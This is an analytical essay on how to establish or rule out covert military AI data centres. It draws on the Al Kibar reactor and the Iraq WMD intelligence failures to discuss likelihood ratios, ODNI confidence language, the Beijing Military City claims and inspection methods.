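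Chips are already smuggled despite export controls, which is the obvious objection to relying on a register. The Supermicro case is a particular problem because a register would depend on records from companies like it. A register that tracked each chip to its final site would make smuggling harder than today's export rules do, but inspectors would still need to check the records against the hardware.

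Chip tracking therefore works best alongside searches for buildings, a combination Scher and Thiergart also recommend. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and the suppliers of these could reveal an undeclared site. They also say inspectors should check declared data centres for hidden rooms. A cluster in such a room would share the known building's cooling equipment and power supply, so nobody looking at a satellite picture would have reason to suspect it.

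Chip tracking is less useful to a member of the public who wonders about their own country's military. The military can buy chips legally or rent them from a cloud company, and the government that keeps the register can classify the entries for those chips.

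## Hidden plants that were judged by what could be seen

The closest real test of the cooling-tower argument is a nuclear reactor that Syria secretly built in the desert. A reactor, like a data centre, produces heat that must be removed, and its walls hide what happens inside. North Korea had a similar reactor at Yongbyon, with a cooling tower beside it. The Syrian building, near Al Kibar, had no tower, and an experienced inspector took this as the most telling sign that it was not a reactor. In 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, confirmed that the building was a reactor.

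### A plain building near the Euphrates

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building at Al-Kibar on 6 September 2007. The claim that it was a reactor emerged mainly through leaks from American and Israeli officials, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history of the site, *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. Many specialists doubted the claim. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said experts who had studied the satellite images thought it "unlikely that this building was a nuclear facility", according to Consortium News' *None of This Month’s Craziest Nuclear Stories Involved North Korea* (2018).

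American intelligence agencies had known about the building for longer. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a press briefing, describes how they found it. From 2001 they had information that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with senior Syrian officials. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region. They searched images of the region and found a large unidentified building near the river. It was already complete on the outside, and they couldn't tell what it was for. One official listed the signs of a reactor that it lacked: a massive electrical supply, massive ventilation and "most importantly a cooling system".

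Syria had disguised the building. It stood in a canyon, behind a bank of earth that blocked the view from below. After finishing the main hall, the builders added thin outer walls and a light roof so that the building's outline no longer resembled Yongbyon's.

*Syria's Short Stack* (Acton, 2008) compares the Syrian site with Yongbyon, which had a cooling tower and a tall, thin stack that vented carbon dioxide from the reactor. Acton was not surprised that the Syrian site had no cooling tower, since a large river can take the heat instead, as it can for a data centre. The missing stack was more puzzling. Acton had argued that if the building was a reactor, it couldn't be close to completion without a stack, but later wrote "I was wrong". American government experts thought that air entered through louvres in two structures against a wall, and that the operators could have pushed a pipe up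 through the false roof once the reactor was running.

The cooling system was missing from early images simply because nobody had built it yet. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, said in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) that pipes for a "massive cooling system" reached the river in the spring of 2007. The pump house and pipeline looked complete only in early August, about a month before the attack.

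Hayden claimed in a speech that the pipes alone would have left "little doubt" that the building was a reactor. Jeffrey Lewis, who founded the Arms Control Wonk website, was suspicious of the speech because it was so flattering to the CIA. The claim is also hard to test, because a foreign intelligence service had already given the agency photographs that showed what the pipes were for. Without such photographs, pipes were easy to misread. Arms Control Wonk (2007) argued in October that if the site had a water pump, a reactor there couldn't be modelled on North Korea's gas-cooled reactors. A reader pointed out that a gas-cooled reactor can pass heat from the gas to a second circuit filled with water, as Yongbyon's did.

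### Photographs from inside

The photographs the CIA received in the spring of 2007 were taken with handheld cameras, inside and outside the building, at several stages of construction. They showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and rows of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods. Analysts linked the photographs to this building by matching the windows, doors and holes in the walls to those in satellite images.

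The journalist Gareth Porter, who argued for years that there was no reactor, found a reason to distrust the photographs. He writes in *Israel’s Ploy Selling a Syrian Nuke Strike* that Hayden admits in his memoir that somebody edited one picture to remove the writing on a truck. That is a good reason to ask where the pictures came from, but they can be checked against evidence that didn't come from their supplier. When Syria blew up the ruin on 10 October 2007, the demolition exposed heavy concrete structures where a computer model based on the photographs had placed the reactor vessel and the heat exchanger rooms.

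The analysts also considered other explanations. An oil-fired power station would have needed fuel tanks and turbines, and an irrigation or water-treatment plant would have needed pipes to carry water to its users. The analysts saw none of these. No power lines left the site either, so the reactor was not meant to generate electricity.

At the 2008 briefing, the officials gave separate levels of confidence for four conclusions:

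| Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium at the time of the attack, higher afterwards |
| The reactor was for a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

The officials did believe the last conclusion. They saw no use for the reactor except making plutonium, and no likely use for the plutonium except weapons. But they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and no work on a weapon, so the conclusion rested mostly on inference.

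American intelligence officials had "absolutely high confidence" that the bombed Syrian building was a reactor, and low confidence only about its purpose. Later writers sometimes confused the two claims. Kelley (2015), for example, wrote in *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* that American intelligence had low confidence that the building was a reactor.

### The case against a reactor

Yousry Abushady was the IAEA's leading specialist on North Korean reactors. He had designed a gas-cooled reactor for his doctorate and visited North Korea 15 times. Two days after the American briefing, he sent his superiors a memo arguing that the building could not be what the CIA claimed.

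Porter reports Abushady's reasons. He estimated that the Yongbyon reactor building was about 50 metres high and the Syrian one only a little more than a third of that. Yongbyon had at least 20 supporting buildings, while the Syrian site had no significant ones. The top of the Yongbyon reactor had 97 openings, but he counted only 52 in the photograph said to come from Al Kibar. He also saw no separate building for used fuel at the Syrian site, though every other reactor of this kind had one. He considered cooling the most telling point, and asked how such a reactor could work "in a desert without a cooling tower".

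Nearly all these arguments depend on the assumption that a Syrian reactor would look like North Korea's. That would be reasonable for a copy built in the open, but less so for a building whose owner was trying to disguise it. The argument about height also depends on none of the building being underground. The site was in a desert but only about a kilometre from the Euphrates, so a reactor there might have used river water for cooling instead of a tower. Under the rule for missing signs, the lack of a tower would count heavily against a reactor only if a reactor at that spot would almost certainly have had one. Abushady may even have misjudged the building because he knew so well what existing reactors looked like.

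Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, cited the lack of anti-aircraft guns in his own defence. In an interview quoted by the Associated Press (2008), he asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without them in open desert, where satellites could watch it. But such guns would certainly have been a clue, so a government hiding a nuclear site would have good reason to leave them out.

Porter also objected that the reactor had no known source of fuel, and this was harder to answer. The CIA had found no fuel plant in Syria, and the one at Yongbyon had made no fuel rods since 1994. When a reporter at the 2008 briefing asked where the uranium would come from, the officials had nothing they could share.

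Abushady said Syrian officials had told him that the building was not a reactor but a store and firing position for missiles, abandoned in 2002. Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, confirmed this to him privately in 2015. His confirmation added little, because he had been publicly denying that the building was a reactor since 2008.

### Which pipes carried the water

Abushady also doubted that pumps at the river could push enough water a kilometre to the building and then through the heat exchangers. The IAEA had found that the pump house had enough electrical power to cool a reactor producing 25 MW of heat, the size of Yongbyon's. If the water warmed by 10°C, the flow would be

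25 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 0.6 cubic metres a second

or about 600 kilograms. Kelley puts the building about 60 metres above the pump house. Lifting that much water 60 metres takes

600 × 9.81 × 60 ≈ 350,000 watts

or around 500 kW with pumps that are 70% efficient. Friction in the pipe would add to this, but the total is still only a few percent of the heat the water could carry away. The distance was therefore not a serious obstacle.

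Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), raised the better objection that the river pump house would send untreated water, full of silt, into the heat exchangers. He could also see no pond or reservoir along the route, so a power failure would stop the cooling at once and the reactor might melt down. He thought the pump house could be a secondary supply at best.

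Kelley argued that the main supply was a water-treatment plant a few kilometres away, which already had mature trees around it in images from 2004. A 5-kilometre pipeline connected the plant to its own walled and guarded pumping station on the river. The plant stood about 50 metres higher than the building, so water would keep flowing downhill during a power cut. The IAEA had labelled the line from the plant to the building as a small pipe for treated water, an electrical connection or both.

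The American account instead described an underground storage tank at the site. It also said that Syria began preparing a pipeline to the treatment plant only after the attack, probably as part of a cover story. Kelley's images count against the pipeline claim, since he could trace the line in 2004. But his point about the lack of a visible reservoir is weak if the tank was underground.

Kelley allowed that the building might have been "a nascent nuclear reactor", and it would have had a better water supply under his theory than under the IAEA's. The dispute was about which pipes were relevant, not whether the building could be cooled, and no version of events required a cooling tower.

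Kelley also used the treatment plant to look for other secret sites. He searched Syria's rivers and major cities for plants of the same design and found one, connected to a salt mine at Tibni. He suggested that the mine might hold debris from Al Kibar or even another hidden facility. But the two plants may match only because the government reused the drawings. The IAEA told him in 2010 that it was not convinced.

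### Uranium and graphite

Syria let inspectors visit Al Kibar once, in June 2008, after it had covered the remains with earth and built over them. The inspectors took samples, and in November the IAEA reported that these contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. Dawn reported that the agency did not consider its findings enough to conclude that there had been a reactor. In 2009 the agency added that the particles were unlikely to have come from Israeli bombs, the source Syria had suggested.

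The critics disputed even this. In Porter's *How Syrian-Nuke Evidence Was Faked*, Kelley recalls one of the inspectors, Orlokh Dorjkhaidav, telling him that every sample from the ground had tested negative and that the only positive one came from a toilet in a support building. Kelley thought an inspector's clothing had probably contaminated it, as had happened on earlier inspections. Kelley made the conversation public only after Dorjkhaidav had died. But the claim about where the particles were found has some support, because David Albright, a former inspector who supported the reactor finding, had also written that they came from a changing room.

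A reactor of this type contains hundreds of tonnes of very pure graphite, and bombing it should have scattered particles everywhere. Abushady took the lack of any such finding as proof that there had been no reactor. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) said that inspectors had found some graphite, but in particles too small to show whether it was pure enough for a reactor. Behrad Nakhai, a nuclear engineer, told Porter that laboratories could have determined the purity. Kelley wrote that the particles were not reactor-grade, which the IAEA had not said.

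In its May 2011 report, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, based on its dimensions, the site's layout, the pumping capacity, the uranium particles and the weakness of Syria's explanations. The agency could do little more to check, because Syria had stopped answering its letters in 2009.

### What inspectors found in 2026

The evidence improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in late 2024. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that samples from that year revealed processed uranium at one of three other places connected with Al Kibar. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another site that Syria had never declared. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was apparently the place Israeli officials call "Site 99", which Israel had watched closely for two years.

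*Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) describes the visit that followed in August. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the inspectors had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the material. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste.

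Meanwhile, workers were digging up Al Kibar itself. The IAEA's report of 1 September is confidential, but several news agencies saw it. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reports that the IAEA found the newly exposed cooling equipment to be "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". The IAEA also confirmed that Al Kibar was a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction, the type that Abushady had ruled out.

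"Consistent with" is a weak claim, because pipes of that size could presumably have served some other plant. The fuel is much stronger evidence. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), the IAEA also established that Syria had made the fuel at its own plant. The CIA had therefore missed a plant that existed, and Porter had wrongly taken the CIA's failure to find one as evidence that Syria had none.

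The news agencies' accounts don't describe the uncovered pipes, so they don't show whether Kelley was right about the main water supply. They also don't explain the missing graphite. Britain's representative treated the reactor as established but said her government still wanted to know where the uranium came from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

The new evidence also bears on the conclusion that American officials held with low confidence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the IAEA linked one of the related sites to "planned reprocessing activities", the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, which was the step missing from the evidence in 2008. Grossi said the design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". With the fuel, access to the site and the government's cooperation, inspectors could establish what the reactor was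 able to do, but they still had to infer what Assad meant to do with it.

### Tanker trucks in Iraq

American analysts had made the opposite mistake in Iraq a few years earlier. In an official intelligence estimate in October 2002, they judged that Iraq had probably stocked at least 100 tonnes of chemical weapons agents, and possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the previous year. Part of their evidence was a type of tanker truck in satellite images of ammunition depots. Iraq had previously used such trucks with its chemical weapons, and the analysts took them for decontamination vehicles. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council a picture of one and called it "a signature item".

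After the invasion, an American-led team of inspectors found no such stockpile and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The presidential commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that analysts had relied too heavily on the tanker trucks. An ammunition depot can also use such trucks to carry water or fight fires.

The commission identified a second error. Analysts thought that activity at the suspected sites was increasing, but they had not realised that the United States was photographing those sites more often. Suppose a truck visits a depot one day in five, and this rate never changes. Ten photographs taken on different days will show it about twice, and 40 will show it about eight times. An analyst who only counts sightings will believe that activity has quadrupled, but dividing sightings by the number of photographs gives about one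 in five both times.

People who count data centres could make the same mistake, since part of the growth in Epoch AI's catalogue reflects more searching.

In the Syrian case, Abushady overestimated how likely a reactor was to have a cooling tower. The Iraq analysts' error was in the other half of the likelihood ratio, because they underestimated how likely an innocent depot was to have a tanker.

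### From reactors to data centres

Al Kibar is most like a hidden data centre in its heat output. A data centre that gives off 25 MW in total, with a PUE of 1.3, has about 19 MW of IT power, enough for roughly 24,000 H100e at Abilene's efficiency. That is well above the 10 MW at which satellites have a good record of finding unconcealed data centres. Satellites also found Al Kibar, but analysts looked in the right region only because they had been following the people involved, and they needed photographs from inside to be sure what it was.

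The reactor never ran, however, so it released no heat. The case shows that people can misread or miss cooling equipment, but not whether a thermal camera would have detected warm water entering the Euphrates.

The reactor at Al Kibar had two practical cooling options, a tower or the river. A data centre has more, so a missing tower is even weaker evidence against a data centre than it was against the reactor.

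A data centre's need for electricity makes it easier to find than a reactor that only makes plutonium. Such a reactor needs power for its pumps and little else, so the lack of heavy power lines at Al Kibar was not evidence against a reactor there. A data centre that gives off 25 MW of heat has to receive 25 MW of electricity or generate it on site.

A covert data centre would be harder to recognise than the reactor at Al Kibar. Al Kibar stood alone in a remote canyon, and analysts had few other explanations to rule out. Only North Korea had built that type of reactor in the previous 35 years, so the tubes and steel liner were distinctive. A covert data centre could stand among hundreds of similar warehouses, and a photograph of its interior might show the same racks as any commercial site. Even proof that the building was full of AI chips would not show that it was military, because it could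 belong to a business such as a bank.

The greatest difference is what remains afterwards. Processed uranium is rare outside the nuclear industry, and inspectors were still finding particles of it 17 years after the attack. Computing leaves no comparable residue. If the owner of a data centre removed the racks, a floor sample might contain copper, silicon and traces of coolant, which could come from almost any building full of electronics.

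The IAEA also had a legal basis for its questions, because Syria had signed an agreement that required it to declare its reactor. The agency insisted that Syria could not keep inspectors out of a site just because it was military. Syria still held them off for years, but the obligation remained in force after the government that had broken it fell. No such agreement covers data centres yet.

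## What would establish a covert military data centre

At the 2008 briefing on Al Kibar, American officials gave separate levels of confidence for four conclusions, because the evidence that strongly supported identifying the building as a reactor was only weak evidence of its purpose. A claim that a building is a covert military data centre also needs separate levels of confidence, because it combines five claims: the site is a data centre; it is operating; it holds a stated number of AI chips; a military body controls or uses it; and somebody is deliberately concealing its existence or function.

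The combination is less probable than any of its parts. Suppose that each part has an 85% chance of being true if the parts before it are true. The probability of all five is then

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

so the whole claim is more likely to be false than true, even though every step looked fairly safe.

### What each part needs

| Claim | Sufficient evidence | Evidence that only suggests it | Innocent explanation to exclude |
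|---|---|---|---|
| The site is a data centre | A visit, or interior photographs that match the building's known features | Cooling equipment, generators and a substation | A factory, cold store or hospital |
| It is operating | Weeks of steady power use with matching heat output | Finished cooling equipment, parked cars, a few warm chillers | Tests before opening |
| It holds a stated quantity of AI chips | A count of the chips, checked against the makers' records | Power capacity, a tender | Cryptocurrency mining, ordinary servers, half-empty racks |
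| A military body controls or uses it | An official admission, or an authentic document that names both the building and the user | Guards, a location on a base, staff with security clearances | A commercial tenant, or a different secret on the same land |
| Somebody is concealing it | A disguise or a false declaration, once the true function is known | Silence, missing records, refused interviews | Commercial confidentiality, or simply that nobody has asked |

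Evidence gathered from outside a site can sometimes settle whether it is a data centre. If a building has all the usual equipment, draws a steady 50 MW and receives no truckloads of raw material, few other explanations remain. The main one is a cryptocurrency mine, which would undermine only the claim that the site houses AI chips.

A finished site may not be in use. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP of a study by the think tank CSIS, describes Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground site in Iran. The satellite evidence points to continuing construction but includes no secure transport vehicles or signs of radiation, which suggests that nobody is processing nuclear material there yet. At a data centre, the equivalent signs would be heat and power use. An investigator would have to watch these for some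 weeks, because engineers often test a new cooling system with electric heaters that simulate the servers' heat.

Establishing that a site holds a stated number of chips requires a count or delivery records. Power use is too rough a guide, because computing per megawatt differs so much between sites such as Abilene and Horinger, and because the racks may hold disks instead of chips.

The user of a data centre is harder to identify, even when the operator's customers are known. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, reports that China Telecom Xinjiang operates at least four data centres and serves organisations designated as military or intelligence agencies. This makes military use of one of those data centres more likely, but it doesn't show which one, or whether the customers buy computing rather than, say, network connections.

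Concealment is deliberate, so a lack of publicity can't establish it. Most owners whose sites are missing from Epoch AI's catalogue are presumably hiding nothing. Evidence of a disguise would be enough, such as the false outer walls at Al Kibar or the cover story that presented the National Reconnaissance Office's headquarters as a contractor's offices. But these disguises proved concealment only after somebody had established what the buildings really were.

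### Adding up the evidence

Investigators usually have several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. Suppose somebody claims that a particular warehouse contains a large cluster of AI chips, and that one such warehouse in a thousand does. The prior odds are then 1 to 999. Three pieces of evidence turn up, with invented likelihood ratios:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
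|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures of heavy cooling and power equipment | 50 | 50 to 999 | 4.8% |
| A record of AI servers bought for the address | 20 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| Authenticated photographs of the interior | 50 | 50,000 to 999 | 98% |

With the satellite pictures alone, the claim that the warehouse holds AI chips is still very probably false, even though the pictures would look damning in a newspaper. All three pieces of evidence together raise its probability to 98%. They don't establish that the user is military, because a bank with its own cluster could produce exactly the same evidence.

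Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces are independent. If the claim is false, three independent pieces require three separate accidents or deceptions. If one person supplied both the purchase record and the photographs, a single forger could account for both. The correct multiplier for the photographs is then

P(photographs, if the claim is true and the record exists) ÷ P(photographs, if the claim is false and the record exists)

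Someone who forged a purchase record might well forge photographs too, so this ratio could be as low as 2. The final odds would then be 2,000 to 999, a probability of 67% instead of 98%.

It can be hard to spot when pieces of evidence share an origin. Five newspapers may rely on one official, or an imagery analyst may see the expected features because a colleague has already said what the building is. The CIA's photographs of Al Kibar were more convincing because satellite pictures from a different source showed matching windows and doors.

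### Stating probability and confidence

American intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for such results. It comes from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all the agencies it oversees. The directive attaches phrases to ranges of probability:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
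| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In these terms, the probability that the warehouse is a covert military data centre rises from "almost no chance" to a "roughly even chance" and then to "almost certain". A long chain of claims is risky because a conclusion that depends on five steps, each "very likely" at 85%, is "unlikely".

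ODNI treats confidence separately from probability. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them.

Readers have confused them anyway. In a 2019 paper that ODNI released five years later, the National Intelligence University (2024) says this is because the directive never defined confidence levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All emphasised source quality, while some also considered the number of assumptions or the potential for deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

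The paper gives "almost certainly", followed by "low confidence", as an example of a nonsensical pairing. That seems right, because doubts about the evidence ought to affect the probability as well. Suppose an analyst of the warehouse case thinks there is a 20% chance that one person forged both the purchase record and the photographs. If so, only the satellite pictures count. The overall probability is

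0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 4.8% ≈ 79%

which is merely "likely". For a claim about a secret data centre, an explanation like this is more useful than the word "moderate".

ODNI also requires analysts to state the assumptions a judgment depends on, assess other plausible explanations and, where appropriate, identify observations that would change their minds, but few public claims about secret data centres meet all three requirements.

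### Beijing Military City

Joe Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge military construction site near Beijing could hide a data-centre campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was giving a personal opinion.

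The site became widely known in January 2025, when the Financial Times described it using satellite pictures and interviews with current and former American officials. Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon* summarises the report. The site covers 6 square kilometres, about 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing. More than 100 cranes were at work, and military experts suspected the excavations were for bunkers. Signs warned against drones and photography. A former American intelligence official expected the complex to replace the Cold War command centre in the nearby Western Hills.

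*China builds huge new military command center in Beijing*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that major work began in mid-2024. The site had no property developers' showrooms, and official Chinese sources online did not mention it. The Wall Street Journal says Beijing has not publicly revealed what it is building.

Even the command centre is not firmly established. According to The Tribune, Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, saw "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways" but said a fuller assessment needed more information. Asia Times reports that Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank, thinks the site looks more like an administrative complex or a large training base than a nuclear bunker. None of these accounts mentions a data centre, and they aren't independent sources, because most of their information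 about the site comes from the Financial Times.

Webster argues that the site is big enough for an AGI campus, that its military purpose would justify heavy security, and that Qinglong Lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He adds that developers prefer to train a model on one large campus. He thinks the site probably contains a hardened command centre but may also have other roles.

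Most of this evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a site that was only a command centre would also have guards, a photography ban and official silence. The preference for a single campus is a reason to expect a large site somewhere, but not at this address. Size is weak evidence because racks drawing a gigawatt would occupy only about 5,000 square metres, less than a thousandth of the site. Webster compares the site with Meta's "~92 acre" campus in Louisiana, but that figure seems to be the floor space of Meta's buildings, announced as 4 million square feet, not the land area.

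The lake is the most interesting part of the argument because anyone can test it. As a rough guide, a lake loses about 30 watts per square metre for each degree that it is warmer than normal. To get rid of a gigawatt while warming by 5°C, it would need an area of

1,000,000,000 ÷ (30 × 5) ≈ 6.7 million square metres

or 6.7 square kilometres, more than the whole construction site. A smaller lake would warm further. Still water is therefore a poor place to hide that much heat, and a thermal satellite could measure the change. Lakes around Beijing also normally freeze in winter. If a large part of this one stayed open through a cold January, free satellite pictures would show it.

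Of the five claims, only military control has reasonable support so far. In January 2025 the site was still full of excavations, so it was not operating then. Nobody has published evidence of a data centre's cooling equipment, a power supply of hundreds of megawatts or a delivery of AI chips. Webster mentions training runs that use hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs. By Epoch AI's estimates, the equivalent of a million H100s would have been more than half of the AI computing power that Chinese companies had bought officially or smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. The site is secret, but its secrecy can't count as concealment of a data centre until somebody shows that there is one.

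Webster acknowledges that his "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence. Even so, several observations could make a difference:

| Observation | Effect on the probability of a large AI campus |
|---|---|
| New substations and lines able to carry hundreds of megawatts | Raises it greatly, since a command centre should need far less |
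| A large field of chillers, or a pumping station and outfall on the lake | Raises it, especially if the capacity is far beyond what offices need |
| A record of AI servers delivered to the site | Raises it, if the record is authentic |
| Open water on the lake in a cold January | Raises it somewhat, after checks for other sources of warm water |
| A lake that freezes and warms as it did before 2024 | Lowers it for a campus cooled by the lake, but not by other means |
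| A finished site with a supply of only 20 MW | Nearly rules out a gigawatt campus, but not a small computer hall |
| More guards or continued official silence | Hardly changes it |

Until some of these observations are available, the probability of a covert military data centre should stay about where it was before Webster suggested one. The much smaller claim that the finished complex will contain some classified computers is very likely true, as it would be of any modern command centre.

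### What inspectors could settle

Baker and colleagues note a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it, and treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Inspectors inside the building could tell very quickly whether it is a data centre and is running. They could also count the chips and compare serial numbers with sales records. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips a state had registered were missing, looking for 60 randomly chosen registered chips would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

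Nuclear inspectors have long done similar work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they measure material at declared plants, install surveillance and check that the layout matches the declared design. At a data centre, inspectors would compare the floor plan, power supply and cooling with the computers the owner has declared. They would have reason to ask about cooling for 100 MW in a building declared at 30 MW, though a hidden room would be harder to explain. The extra cooling wouldn't prove a violation, because the Google site in Omaha and the NSA site in Utah both seem to have a lot of spare cooling capacity.

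Inspectors would find it harder to learn what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose that trusted computers rerun random parts of an owner's declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also use sensors on the power supply to check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity. These methods still have unsolved technical problems. They would also reveal only the type of work, and a military body might run the same software as a commercial customer.

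Interviews could help identify who uses the data centre. Inspectors could ask technicians, managers and accountants separately who gives them instructions and who pays, then look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues think interviews are relatively simple and have ample precedent, but interviews are less useful if the people involved lie well. Programmes that encourage staff to report violations have a similar weakness, because a report is less likely when only a few loyal people know the secret.

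Inspectors first need to know which building to visit. In nuclear agreements, national intelligence agencies tip off the IAEA about suspect sites, and the IAEA combines these tips with its own information. Its original system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, according to Baker. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Many states have since accepted an additional agreement that makes it politically much easier to investigate a suspect site.

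Baker finds no known major failure in the strengthened system. This is encouraging, but few attempts to cheat it are known, and an undiscovered violation wouldn't be on the record.

### When a state refuses access

A refusal to allow inspection is evidence only to the extent that a state hiding a data centre is more likely to refuse than one that isn't. The United States reportedly asked for years to see China's command complex in the Western Hills, and China refused (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). China had an obvious reason to refuse, because the complex really was a command centre. A refusal to open Beijing Military City would be just as easy to explain, whether or not it contained a data centre.

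Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state with a secret AI campus on a military site would refuse a foreign visit 90% of the time, and a state with only a command bunker there would refuse 80% of the time. A refusal would be only about 1.1 times as likely from the state with the campus, so it would be almost worthless as evidence. Now suppose that both states have signed an agreement that, as in nuclear arms control, allows visits but limits what inspectors may see and lets local officials accompany them throughout. If the state with only a bunker then refused just 10% of the time and the other still refused 90%, a refusal would be nine times as likely from the state with the campus.

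An agreement can also specify what happens after a refusal. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could define a lack of cooperation as a violation in itself, or presume that it indicates a more serious one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Other states could then respond without proving what was in the building. But the five claims about the site would remain unproven, which matters if anybody is considering an attack. Computing leaves no lasting residue, so inspectors who are kept waiting would want to watch what leaves the site.

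### Establishing that there is no such site

A sound negative finding is possible, but it has to be specific. Someone could disprove the claim that "on 1 December 2026, no data centre with more than 50 MW of IT power was operating in this province, apart from those on the attached list." The claim that "there are no secret data centres" is much harder to test because it doesn't specify a size, a place or a date.

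Next, the search has to cover features that every site of that size must have. A site with 50 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 draws 65 MW and releases it as heat, so the search has to include any power supply and any heat outlet of that capacity, including on-site generators, air shafts and pipes into rivers.

Coverage should reflect where a site is likely to be, not just how much area was searched. Suppose investigators examine 98% of a province perfectly, but the remaining 2% is closed military land, where a covert site, if one exists, has a 50% chance of being. If the prior probability that a site exists was 10%, finding nothing lowers it only to 5.3%. Access to the military land may matter more than another thousand satellite pictures. The IAEA had a similar difficulty. Baker judges that its older agreements did not enable it to verify that a state had no undeclared plants.

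The searchers also need to know how often they miss a site, which requires tests on sites like the ones they are looking for. The tests could include converted warehouses, underground sites and buildings with unusual cooling, with the answers withheld from the search team. If the team found all 60 such sites in a test, its true detection rate would probably be at least 95%, by the same arithmetic as for Clymer's classifier. If the search also covered 95% of possible locations, weighted by likelihood, it would have about a 90% chance of detecting a real site. Finding nothing would then lower a 10% prior probability that a site exists to about 1.1%, which is "almost no chance" in ODNI's terms.

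That result holds only if the searchers have explained every candidate they found. By Parshall's counts, this is realistic in the United States for sites above 150 MW, because a team could visit every other large industrial user. It is not realistic for 25 kW clusters, because nearly a million commercial buildings would need an explanation.

A second method strengthens the finding if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Electricity records and satellite pictures might both miss a disguised site with its own generators, but fuel deliveries or an account of the country's AI chips might reveal it. The published finding should include the list of known sites, the places the team couldn't enter, the test results and the assumptions about concealment, so that others can check how much the finding depends on each.

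The finding also goes out of date. Most data centres take at least 18 months to plan and build, so a province with no suspicious construction is unlikely to have a large new site within a year. Converting an existing factory with a big power supply might take less time, so investigators would have to keep checking those factories. The data centres on the attached list need separate checks because any of them could be doing classified work.
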